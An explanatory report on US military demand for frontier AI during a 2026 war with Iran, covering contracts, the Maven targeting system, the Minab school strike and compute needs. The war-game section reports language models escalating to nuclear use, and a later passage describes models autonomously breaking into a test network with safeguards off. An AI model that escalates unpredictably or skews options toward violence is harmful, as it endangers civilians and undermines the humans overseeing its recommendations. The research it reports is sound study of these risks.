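# Wartime military demand for frontier AI and government pressure on private AI developers

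## Frontier AI companies and their military customers

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It can write, program, analyse documents and images, and increasingly carry out long tasks on a computer without step-by-step instructions. Private companies make nearly all frontier models. The main US developers are Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and xAI (Grok). During 2025 and 2026 the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the administration also calls the Department of War) became a customer of all four, and US forces used such models in Operation Epic Fury, their 2026 campaign against Iran. A state at war can therefore come to depend on a product that its maker may refuse to supply, run short of, or fail to make work.

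### How a model is made and run

To build a model, developers train a network of billions of adjustable numbers. They feed it enormous quantities of text and other data, and an algorithm repeatedly corrects the numbers until the network is good at predicting what comes next. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse some requests. The final numbers, called weights, are stored in a very large file, and anyone with that file and enough suitable chips can run the model.

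Running a trained model is called inference. The model takes in text as tokens, units of about three-quarters of an English word, and produces its answer one token at a time, doing a new calculation for each. A 1,500-word intelligence summary takes about 2,000 tokens of output, plus the tokens in the model's input. An AI agent, a model that works through a task by itself, opening files and checking its own results, can use far more. The developer pays for training before anyone uses the model, but the cost of inference grows with every request, and a war would mostly add to the demand for inference.

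This division gives both the developer and the data centre operator power over how a model is used. The developer usually keeps the weights to itself and lets customers send requests over a network. It decides what the model learns to refuse, writes the usage policy (its rules on what customers may do), and chooses when to release or retire a version. The operator decides whose requests reach the chips and how much capacity each customer gets, and it can cut off a model even if it has no right to alter it. The operator is often a cloud company, which rents out computing over a network. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle fill that role for the Pentagon. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* explains that this lets the Pentagon run models on existing secure systems.

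If the military runs a model inside its own closed network, the developer may see little of what users do with it, but the military still needs the developer for the next version. Open models are the exception because their developers publish the weights, so a customer can inspect them, modify them and keep a copy that nobody can withdraw.

### Why the Pentagon buys models

Defence money built much of early Silicon Valley, so the present arrangement is partly a return to an earlier relationship. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* (2026) retells the usual account of the split, which begins in 1993, when William Perry, then deputy secretary of defense, told about two dozen defence executives at a Pentagon dinner to expect deep and lasting cuts. Within a couple of decades, mergers had reduced more than 75 defence firms to five. Meanwhile, the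 newer technology companies were making too much money from consumers and businesses to seek military work.

AI brought the Pentagon and technology companies back together, though not smoothly. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, in which Google, Palantir and other companies wrote software to pick out people and objects in drone and satellite footage. Google's employees protested, and in 2018 the company said that it would not renew its contract. That same year the Pentagon conceded that its disjointed information systems were not keeping up with its need for data and AI, and announced that it would buy commercial cloud services. In 2022 Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon shared a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, and in 2024 the Pentagon created a new office, the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, to bring ChatGPT-type models into weapons development, command systems, intelligence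 and administration (Toh and Ayoub, *The Business of Military AI*, 2026). The Pentagon was already renting computing power by then, so renting AI models as well was a small change.

Cost is much of the reason the Pentagon buys frontier models instead of building them. Its AI strategy relies on the "hundreds of billions" that private investors are putting into American AI, while its entire 2026 budget request for autonomy and autonomous systems, including drones, was $13.4 billion. To build its own frontier model, the Pentagon would have to match the developers' spending, hire their researchers, and repeat the effort within months as the model became outdated. Buying also has drawbacks. Toh and Ayoub doubt that the Pentagon always has enough access to proprietary systems to test them properly and monitor their performance. The Pentagon has also come to favour "other transaction" agreements,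 which skip much of the ordinary procurement procedure. These are fast, but one expert told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that they are also a perfect vehicle for sweetheart deals.

### The 2025 contracts and GenAI.mil

In July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million, for AI agents that would work "across a variety of mission areas". *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) notes that the Pentagon did not specify which missions.

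The Pentagon may spend up to a contract's $200 million ceiling, but the ceiling does not commit it to spending that much. Even the full sum is small for these companies, so the threat of losing such a contract is weak leverage by itself. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026), a Romanian newspaper report, and $200 million is about 0.25 per cent of that.

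Most Pentagon staff use the models through GenAI.mil, a portal that opened on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini as its first model. Its security grade is Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified data (Department of War, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform*, 2025). The portal did not add ChatGPT and Grok until 31 August 2026 (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026).

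Published user counts are imprecise. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, put the number of AI users in the department at 80,000 in December 2025. About two months later, the GenAI.mil portal had passed a million unique users, and five of the six military services had made it their main AI platform, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*. In June 2026, Michael said that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day" (DefenseScoop, 2026). That is hard to believe, because CDAO (2026) reported that same month that just over 1.6 million people had ever used the portal. The latest count, more than 2 million users in one week (Graham, 2026), at least covers a defined period. By that count, more than half of a workforce of roughly 3.5 million now uses the portal.

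*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) cites an official who said that 20 minutes with a private Claude subscription at home equalled four hours on government systems. The official complained of being unable to build agents on GenAI.mil, connect other software to it or use it inside an email inbox. The CDAO reports that staff have deployed hundreds of thousands of agents on the platform, so it and the official may mean different things by "agent".

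### The January 2026 memorandum and the classified networks

On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum that set the terms for later purchases (Department of War, 2026). It orders the military to become an "AI-first" force and tells staff to treat delay as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not reliably do what people intend. Two of its instructions directly affect developers.

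Hegseth wanted models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. A developer's usage policy normally permits less than the law does. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the only remaining limits are the law and the Pentagon's own directives, which the Pentagon can rewrite.

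The memorandum also requires vendors to make it possible to deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release, and the Pentagon is to treat this as a primary criterion when it buys. The rule makes the military more dependent on developers, since even a securely held copy of last year's weights would not meet it. But the memorandum also orders that systems be modular enough for the Pentagon to swap one company's component for another's, which would make it less dependent on any single developer.

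On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI on its classified networks. It named seven companies and, as Breaking Defense (2026) reported, added Oracle later the same day. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists the eight as SpaceX (which had bought xAI in February), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements cover "lawful operational use" at Impact Level 6, for secret data, and Impact Level 7, a semi-official label for even more sensitive material. The Pentagon calls all eight frontier AI companies, though the term fits some of them loosely. Three were included largely for their cloud services, Nvidia is best known for chips, and Reflection, a startup that Nvidia backs, had yet to release a model.

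Some of the formal contracts were still to come when the Pentagon announced the deals, a Pentagon official told the Miami Herald, and the Pentagon did not disclose what it was paying. The terms also differ between companies. According to Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026), one company's agreement calls for human oversight of missions in which AI systems act autonomously or semi-autonomously, and requires use consistent with constitutional rights. At least one developer could therefore still negotiate its own wording four months after Hegseth's instruction.

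### What the contracts contain

The fullest public account of the contracts is The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). It draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents, many of them heavily redacted, obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. In July 2025, all four developers agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting".

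Much of the contracts' text covers exchanges of people and information. The Pentagon may share test data drawn from its own tasks, briefings on operational missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. In return, the developers brief the Pentagon on how their models perform and where the technology is heading, comment on its AI strategy, and send engineers and policy staff to tabletop exercises. Google also agreed to report on how adversaries use AI. All four companies are to forecast the risks of coming models so that the Pentagon can "avoid strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that this is a conflict of interest because the companies are judging their own products. The reason given in the contracts is that developers have a clear view of the next models. This is true, but it also makes an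 outside check hard to arrange.

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI amended its contract and agreed to supply its models for use on classified networks. The amendment lets the company post engineers to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations. The military could therefore come to rely on a developer's staff in the field as well as on its software. The amendment also has a section headed "System Oversight", which the government blacked out entirely. The released Google and xAI papers have no such section, but the government has yet to hand over their contracts for classified networks, which might. It is unclear how much any developer knows about how the military uses its model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said when asked that he did not know whether his company's tools had played a part in an American strike that killed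 Iranian schoolchildren.

It is disputed whether OpenAI agreed to give the Pentagon a version of its model with "minimal refusal rates". Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found a request for such a model in the released files. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI says that the Pentagon proposed the wording in a draft, that the company rejected it, and that the final agreement omits it.

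### Refusal, shortage and failure

A military customer can lose the use of a model in three ways, and the remedies differ.

A company may refuse to sell to the military, or may sell only with limits, as Anthropic did. When it would not drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk. A model can also refuse requests that it was trained to decline, which is why the disputed clause matters. The obvious remedy is to switch suppliers, but that takes time. In September 2026, about six months after the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, Michael told reporters that roughly 90 per cent of classified work had moved to other companies' models, and he was pleased with the change. Some wars last less than six months, however. The government's alternative is to compel the company by contract or by law.

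A shortage occurs when the developer is willing and the model works, but there are too few chips, too little electricity or too little approved classified capacity to serve everyone. The January memorandum makes this a real possibility because its plan draws on computing that private investors are building mainly for commercial customers. A government can order a company to serve the military first, but this delays service to other customers and does not produce more chips.

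A model can fail by giving wrong answers, going offline, being compromised by an attacker or falling behind its rivals. Toh and Ayoub warn that errors can cascade until a system mistakes civilians for targets, and that operators may defer to the machine even when the rules require them to check it. They cite autonomous drones that American startups sent to Ukraine, which proved error-prone and easy to jam. Legal compulsion is least useful against failure, because a company can obey every order and still deliver a model that gives wrong answers.

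The cases can be hard to tell apart from the outside. When a developer has too few chips and serves its civilian customers first, a commander sees a refusal as well as a shortage. A model that declines a request during an operation looks faulty to its user. Michael has defended the move to several suppliers on two of the three grounds. In May he said that the Pentagon's one partner "didn't really want to work with us" in the way the Pentagon wanted, and in September he asked what would have happened if that partner's model had fallen behind the frontier. Having several suppliers helps with both problems, but it helps much less with a shortage, because the suppliers compete for many of the same chips and much of the same electricity.

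## What armed forces use frontier models for in war

In the Iran war, US forces used frontier models mainly inside the Maven Smart System, a larger piece of software that commanders use to find targets, choose weapons and track the results. Officials tend to credit the whole system's output to "AI", though much of it comes from techniques older than ChatGPT. If a developer refused, ran short or failed, the Pentagon's loss would therefore depend on which parts of the work need a frontier model.

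### How the Maven Smart System works

The Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven, in which Palantir, a data-analysis company, replaced Google as the main contractor. The most detailed public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It draws on Palantir's demonstrations and unpublished documents, and on interviews in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. Demonstrations show what a product can do, which may differ from how a headquarters uses it under pressure.

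The process starts with data from satellites, drones, ground radars, listening equipment and people's written reports. In 2024 US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, fed 179 sources into Maven. Before that, analysts might carry printouts between terminals that could not exchange data. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, says that they spent 97 per cent of their time assembling data and 3 per cent analysing it.

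Computer vision, software trained to recognise objects in images, then searches the pictures and draws a yellow box around each possible target. An analyst is supposed to confirm or correct each identification. These models are narrow because engineers train them on labelled images of particular things, such as vehicles, and they cannot write a paragraph or plan a mission. They make many mistakes. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven was correct less than 30 per cent of the time. The models have probably improved since.

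Next, Maven puts the detections on one shared map with the positions of friendly forces and civilian populations. This step is mostly data engineering to make incompatible formats work together. It may also be the step users value most. The Pentagon's AI chief says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026).

Palantir connects the frontier model to the map through a layer called the Artificial Intelligence Platform. An officer can then ask in ordinary English what the system holds on an area, have documents summarised, or request possible courses of action. Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that a language model can find patterns over time in thousands of computer-vision detections. Another tool helps staff work out which intelligence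 they may share with allies. Claude was the model behind all of this until the Pentagon broke with Anthropic.

Accounts differ on how far Claude's role in targeting went. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Military Times, 2026) reports that Claude ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that it was a chatbot that sat on top of existing software in a few tightly controlled places and had no connection to weapons. Defense One (2026) likewise treats Claude as one component of Maven and criticises the idea of a "Claude-based system" that runs operations. These accounts could both be true if officers pasted target lists into a chatbot and asked it to rank them. No public record shows how many targets went through Claude in that way.

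The last steps are the decision and the strike. Once a user has picked a target, a recommendation algorithm ranks the available aircraft and other weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel. Older software handles this calculation well because it uses known quantities. The user chooses an option, orders the strike from the same screen, and watches the result through the same sensors. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, says humans keep the final decision on what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*.

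Only one layer of Maven needs a large language model, and the best-documented gain in productivity came before Claude was part of it. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq invasion's targeting cell, which had more than 2,000. Palantir did not announce its partnership to put Claude on classified networks until November 2024. An anonymous official told Manson that language models add a fivefold increase in targeting speed to the tenfold increase from computer vision, but CSIS gives no measurement to support either number.

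The replacement of Claude offers a second test. In March, Palantir faced having to rebuild parts of Maven because it had built many of the system's prompts and workflows with Anthropic's tools (Reuters, *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*). By October, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, was saying that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). The successors he named include models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and open models such as Nvidia's Nemotron (Clubic, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). Sankar sells the platform, so he has an incentive to present models as interchangeable. If he is right, though, Maven needs a good language model but not one from a particular developer, and a model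 that the Pentagon holds itself is good enough for some of its tasks.

### The figures from Operation Epic Fury

Most of the official numbers come from Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, who testified to a House subcommittee on 14 May. In his *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), he credited Maven and a companion data platform with enabling US forces to strike "upwards of 13,000 targets" within weeks. In September he said this took 38 days, or about 340 targets a day (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). US forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven.

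Stanley wrote that Maven had compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds", and a page later in the same statement that the time needed to synchronise targeting across Central Command's region had fallen "from weeks to hours". He may have been describing different stages of the work, since spotting a launcher is quicker than getting several headquarters to agree on a plan, but he did not define either measure. Sankar has said that planning 1,000 strikes in a day used to take 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. There is no published method for any of these three claims.

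The user numbers are also hard to reconcile. Stanley reported more than 50,000 users in May and a fourfold increase during the operation. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said in September that Maven had grown from about 50,000 users in January, before the war, to over 100,000. Mazol's January figure implies that the user base had barely grown by May, which conflicts with Stanley's fourfold increase unless that increase referred only to Central Command.

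Stanley's testimony is decent evidence that the US military can now process targets very fast, but it doesn't show how accurate or militarily effective the strikes were. He did not say how many of the 13,000 targets struck were what the planners believed them to be, how many were destroyed, how many civilians died, or whether Iran's forces fought any worse as a result. He also did not estimate what the same aircraft and missiles would have hit without Maven, or separate the language model's contribution from that of the rest of the system.

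### Uses beyond targeting

Language models have their clearest advantage over older software in intelligence analysis, because so much of the material is text. Scientific American describes Claude turning large amounts of unstructured information into readable intelligence. Central Command used it in the Iran campaign for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026).

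For planning, Stanley's office is building a simulation environment, Ender's Foundry, where the military can try out new tactics. It is also working with US European Command on AI agents to support decisions at headquarters. There is much less evidence from real operations. CSIS cites reports that US forces used Claude, through an unspecified Palantir system, in the operation that captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. Claude's role is not public, and Reuters could not determine whether the military had used Maven in the raid at all. The public evidence supports only the claim that Claude was involved in some way, although the operation is often cited as the first combat use of a frontier model.

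Logistics gets less attention, but the accounts of it are more specific. Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo for the whole US military, put data scientists on its operations floor during Epic Fury and had them build a working prototype within 24 hours of hearing each problem. They made about 33 tools in two weeks, according to The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says*. One summarised the State Department cables most likely to affect access to bases and airspace. Another summarised the previous day's movements in about 15 seconds, a job that had occupied four or five people for hours. All of this comes from one official, who also said that only about half of the tools remain in use, which is more believable than a claim that they all succeeded.

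In cyber operations the models may be the main instrument, since finding and exploiting software flaws largely means reading and writing code. Some of the military's uses are routine. The leader of a Pentagon task force told a conference, according to MeriTalk, that an agent it built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division cut one cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15. Cyber Command and Johns Hopkins University are developing a system of agents for cyber operations, according to *Pentaqon süni intellekti zirehli texnikaya və dəniz dronlarına inteqrasiya etməyi planlaşdırır* (2026), a summary by the Azerbaijani news agency Report of a US Government Accountability Office review.

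The National Security Agency, the Pentagon's signals-intelligence and code-breaking agency, has reportedly used Mythos, an Anthropic model known for its skill at hacking, even though the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic. DW reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC in May that the company remained a supply-chain risk but spoke of Mythos as a separate case. If the reports are right, the government made an exception for the capability that was hardest to get elsewhere.

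Other developers have since caught up. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run. Before April, no model had beaten even the institute's easier test network. A guarded military network would be harder, because the test had no active defenders, the models ran with their safeguards off, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start.

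Drones, by contrast, depend mostly on other kinds of AI. The Accountability Office reviewed ten military and intelligence projects and found that the military's main priority was automatic target recognition, a computer-vision task. Special Operations Command is developing software to let air and sea drones from different manufacturers work together autonomously, and Stanley's office is testing a semi-autonomous swarm called Swarm Forge. A frontier model could plan a swarm's mission beforehand or write its software, but a small drone cannot carry the hardware to run one, so it must recognise targets using only its onboard systems.

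Office work probably has the most users. Staff use GenAI.mil to search the US Code, draft documents and ask about the law of armed conflict. The Army gave its recruiters a chatbot, Staff Sgt. Star, that tells them which waiver an applicant needs. In an emergency the military could do without most of these uses for a while, but they share computing capacity and suppliers with more urgent work.

### Models in war games

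Researchers have tested how language models make decisions in simulated crises. In the newest experiment, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. The models played 21 games totalling 329 turns, and on each turn they chose from options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose to give way, though some reduced the level of violence.

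Two studies from 2024 used older models. In *Human vs. Machine*, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave teams drawn from 214 national-security experts a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and had language models simulate the same teams. The simulated teams could be more aggressive than the human ones, and changes in the scenario strongly affected them. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had each of five models control eight imaginary nations for 14 turns. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases launched nuclear weapons.

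These results deserve somewhat less weight because players in a game face no real consequences, the designers decide which moves exist, and newer models have replaced all of those tested. No armed force is known to let a language model decide on escalation. The findings matter more for proposing courses of action, which models already do. A model that leans towards escalation can skew the list of options before any human sees it, and an officer who chooses freely from the list would not notice.

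### Automation bias and the Minab school strike

Officials cite human review as the safeguard for every one of these systems. Its main weakness is automation bias, the habit of deferring to the machine, which Toh and Ayoub warn about. Some officers already have a phrase for it, "The computer said to do this", according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by The Decoder. Emelia Probasco, a former Navy officer now at Georgetown University, told the Journal that the military underinvests in the safeguards that would make people check the machine's output.

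Speed makes the problem worse. By Sankar's figure of one person and four hours for 1,000 strikes, that person would have about 14 seconds for each strike. Others would still review the plan, but they too would have 1,000 entries to check. If one entry in a thousand were wrong, a force that carried out one such plan a day would hit one wrong site a day.

The most debated case happened on 28 February, the first day of the war, when two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The school stood on land that had once been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound. Walls separated it from the base by 2017, and a 2018 satellite image showed a football pitch and brightly painted walls. Some US analysts noticed the changes in 2019, but they recorded them in a system that wasn't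 connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a military facility. These details come from a Bloomberg investigation, which NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* summarises.

In March, former military officials blamed people, not the software, for the deadly school strike in Iran (Semafor, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). Officials who later spoke to Bloomberg said that the order for an overwhelming assault had shortened the time for checking targets, that the Pentagon had cut its civilian-protection staff, and that some people at Central Command had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence (Hindustan Times, *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*). Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that no evidence shows a fault in its software, but after the attack it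 built tools to re-check the intelligence behind targets.

The two accounts are compatible. Some people let the record go out of date, and others trusted a system to catch such errors though nobody had made sure it would. The Asser Institute's legal analysis *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* points out that such platforms can flag the age of their data and prompt further checks. If the military did use outdated data, the error was therefore preventable, and failing to configure the system properly would itself breach the duty to take precautions. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

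It has not been established whether any AI model contributed. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site as a target, but a site already on file as a base could reach a target list through an ordinary database search. No public evidence shows that a computer-vision model mislabelled the building or that Claude ranked it. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry as of late October.

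### What an equal opponent would change

All of the combat evidence comes from campaigns against much weaker states. A war with a stronger state such as China would first put communications at risk. The large models behind Maven run in data centres, so a ship or battalion cut off by jamming or a severed cable can't use them. The Marine Corps is testing networks of agents for battalions and smaller units that have lost contact with headquarters, and Stanley plans "data centers in a box" for disconnected forces, but a model that fits in such a box will usually be weaker than the best one in a large data centre. The computer vision on board a drone would keep working, so the frontier model is the part of the system that a unit at the front is most likely to lose.

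An equally capable opponent would also hide better. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets at the front because the rest are under camouflage. Even Iran found gaps in American surveillance. On 1 March one of its drones reached a US operations centre in Kuwait undetected and killed six soldiers, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. Such an opponent would use decoys and false signals to plant errors too. At Minab, a stale record passed through the whole process even though nobody had planted it.

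In such a war, the military would use more tokens each day because there would be more targets, many of them moving, and so more detections to check and more plans to redo. The war would probably also last longer, which would raise total token use further. Epic Fury's 13,000 targets took 38 days. Stanley has said that the Pentagon is very good at tactical uses of AI but not at connecting its data on supplies back through procurement to the factories, which it would need for what he called the 90-day, 120-day and 180-day fight.

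The AI systems would themselves be targets. In the first days of the Iran war, Iranian drones and missiles attacked commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Stanley told Congress that the attackers had understood where their only advantage lay. China could reach more data centres with more missiles, and it could use its own capable models to attack the networks that connect them.

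## How much computing capacity a war would need

Two public figures for US forces' daily token use in the Iran war differ by a factor of 22. Both are small by the AI industry's standards, since even the larger one would require only between 150 and 930 chips. Demand would be much larger if the military gave most of its staff agents that work all day.

### Token counts from the Iran war

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, gave the smaller figure in a speech in May 2026. He said the military had seen "894 million tokens per day in agentic workflows", or tasks given to AI agents, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD planning to address compute ‘bottleneck’ that could hinder AI proliferation*. Spread over Maven's roughly 50,000 users, that is about 18,000 tokens each, or some 13,000 words of reading and writing a day.

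The larger figure comes from the Special Competitive Studies Project (2026), a Washington think tank that wants the Pentagon to arrange wartime access to commercial data centres in advance. In the caption to a video on that proposal, it put the peak during the first 38 days at 20 billion tokens a day, after a rise of 4,425 per cent, which implies a starting count of about 442 million a day. In the same caption, it reported an 89 per cent monthly rise in classified workloads, but did not specify which systems the token count covers.

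The two figures almost certainly measure different things. If they covered the same tokens and 894 million was the daily average, total use over the 38 days would have been about 34 billion tokens, with 20 billion of them used on a single day. The other 37 days would then have averaged 378 million, less than the level before the surge.

It is more likely that the two figures measure different things. Stanley counted only agentic work, while the think tank's "token volume" may include every chat and document summary. His number seems to describe a typical day, while theirs is a peak. They may also differ on whether they count input tokens, which matters a lot because an agent rereads its instructions and earlier results at each step, and so takes in far more text than it writes. In his written testimony to Congress, Stanley used another measure, an eightfold rise in "daily AI data consumption",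 which doesn't match a 45-fold rise in tokens either.

Better numbers may be slow to arrive. Stanley's office has since been renamed and had its website redesigned, and experts have urged it to tell the public as much as it used to, according to Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*.

### From tokens to chips

A rough formula turns tokens into chips. For each token, a model does about two arithmetic operations (a multiplication and an addition) with every weight, or parameter, that it uses. Many frontier models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, and engineers call these the active parameters. Dividing a day's operations by the number that one chip can do in a day gives the number of chips:

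chips needed = (tokens per day × 2 × active parameters) ÷ (chip speed × utilisation × 86,400 seconds)

Utilisation is the share of its top speed that a chip achieves in practice. It can be very low when a model is generating text, because the chip must fetch the model's weights from memory for each new token and spends much of its time waiting for them. Operators reduce this waiting by batching, which means fetching the weights once and applying them to many users' requests together. A commercial service with millions of customers nearly always has enough requests to fill a batch, but a secure network with a few hundred users often has too few.

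All the inputs here are assumptions. Developers of closed models seldom publish active parameter counts, so 100 billion is a guess for a large model. The assumed chip speed of 10^15 operations a second is about that of Nvidia's 2022 H100; newer chips are several times faster. Assumed utilisation is 30 per cent for a well-run shared service and 5 per cent for a scattered one.

At the war's peak, processing 20 billion tokens a day took about 4 × 10^21 operations a day, assuming a model with 100 billion parameters and two operations per parameter for each token. One chip at 30 per cent utilisation performs about 2.6 × 10^19 operations a day, so the peak needed about 150 chips, or about 930 at 5 per cent utilisation. A model ten times larger would have needed about 1,500 to 9,300 chips, still far fewer than at commercial sites with hundreds of thousands.

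Stanley's 894 million tokens would need only 7 chips, or 41 at the lower utilisation. But the model wouldn't fit on seven. If it has a trillion parameters in total, stored at one byte each, it takes at least 13 H100s just to store one copy. Each network that the military keeps separate for security needs its own copy, and a spare would be sensible.

Yet Stanley called compute a bottleneck and said in the same speech that running short worried him more than the adversary did. He may have been arguing for money, but he could also be right. The relevant chips are those already approved for secret data, and a 45-fold jump in use could exceed the capacity of a small supply of them even if nearby commercial data centres had plenty to spare.

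### Agents for three million people

The large case starts from an aim in Stanley's testimony, where he asked how AI-enabled warfighting could be "scaled to over three million users". It assumes that each user uses 10 million tokens a day, about 25 times what Maven's users would have averaged at the war's peak if they accounted for all 20 billion tokens. A single agent running at about 116 tokens a second would use that many in 24 hours, and one that kept rereading long files would reach that total sooner.

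Three million such users would need 30 trillion tokens a day, which would take about 230,000 chips at 30 per cent utilisation or 1.4 million at 5 per cent. The table's electricity figures are based on an assumed 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the servers, networking and cooling.

| Case | Tokens per day | Chips at 30% / 5% utilisation | Megawatts at 30% / 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran war, agentic workflows | 894 million | 7 / 41 | 0.01 / 0.06 |
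| Iran war, peak day | 20 billion | 150 / 930 | 0.2 / 1.4 |
| Three million users at the peak Maven rate (400,000 tokens each) | 1.2 trillion | 9,300 / 56,000 | 14 / 83 |
| Three million users at 10 million tokens each | 30 trillion | 230,000 / 1.4 million | 350 / 2,100 |

The largest AI data centres now draw around a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) of power. The large case would take up about a third of one such site if the military used its chips efficiently, and more than two sites if it used them inefficiently. The war's peak demand would take up very little of any one of them.

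Demand reaches hundreds of thousands of chips because of how many people have agents and how long the agents run. The number of targets has little effect. If a war with China produced ten times as many targets a day as the Iran war, and token use rose in proportion, the formula would give about 1,500 chips at 30 per cent utilisation.

*Data centers could help determine who wins the next war* (Ma, 2026) quotes David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, warning that a shortfall in data storage and computing capacity "could be catastrophic" in war. The Iran figures don't support that warning for chips in general. It is more plausible if staffs already depend on agents for most of their work when the fighting starts. Even then, the military could cut off its own office users first, which would give the government much less reason to take capacity from a developer's civilian customers.

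### What the formula leaves out

Video is probably the largest omission. The narrow computer-vision models that search drone footage are much smaller than a frontier model, and neither token figure has to include them. If the military used a frontier model instead, at one frame a second and 250 tokens a frame, a single feed would produce 21.6 million tokens a day, and about 900 feeds would equal the war's peak. A hundred thousand feeds would need about 17,000 chips at 30 per cent utilisation. Radar and intercepted signals would add more, though software usually filters them before a language model processes the results.

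The formula also spreads the work evenly over 24 hours. If all of a day's requests arrived within eight hours, the military would need three times as many chips or its users would have to wait. Some jobs can run overnight, but a commander under missile attack can't put off a request until the chips are free.

Each token takes more computation when the context is long, because the model compares every new token with those before it. The formula leaves out this step, called attention. Attention adds little computation in a short chat, but in an agent's session of several hundred thousand tokens it can take more than everything else combined, depending on the model's design. The stored context also takes up memory, so each chip can serve fewer users at a time and utilisation falls.

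Retraining a model on battlefield data would take far less computing capacity than training a new frontier model from scratch. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, compared with two for inference. Retraining the same model on 100 billion tokens of new data would take roughly 330 chips for a week. The military might do this often, as the enemy changed its camouflage or radio procedures.

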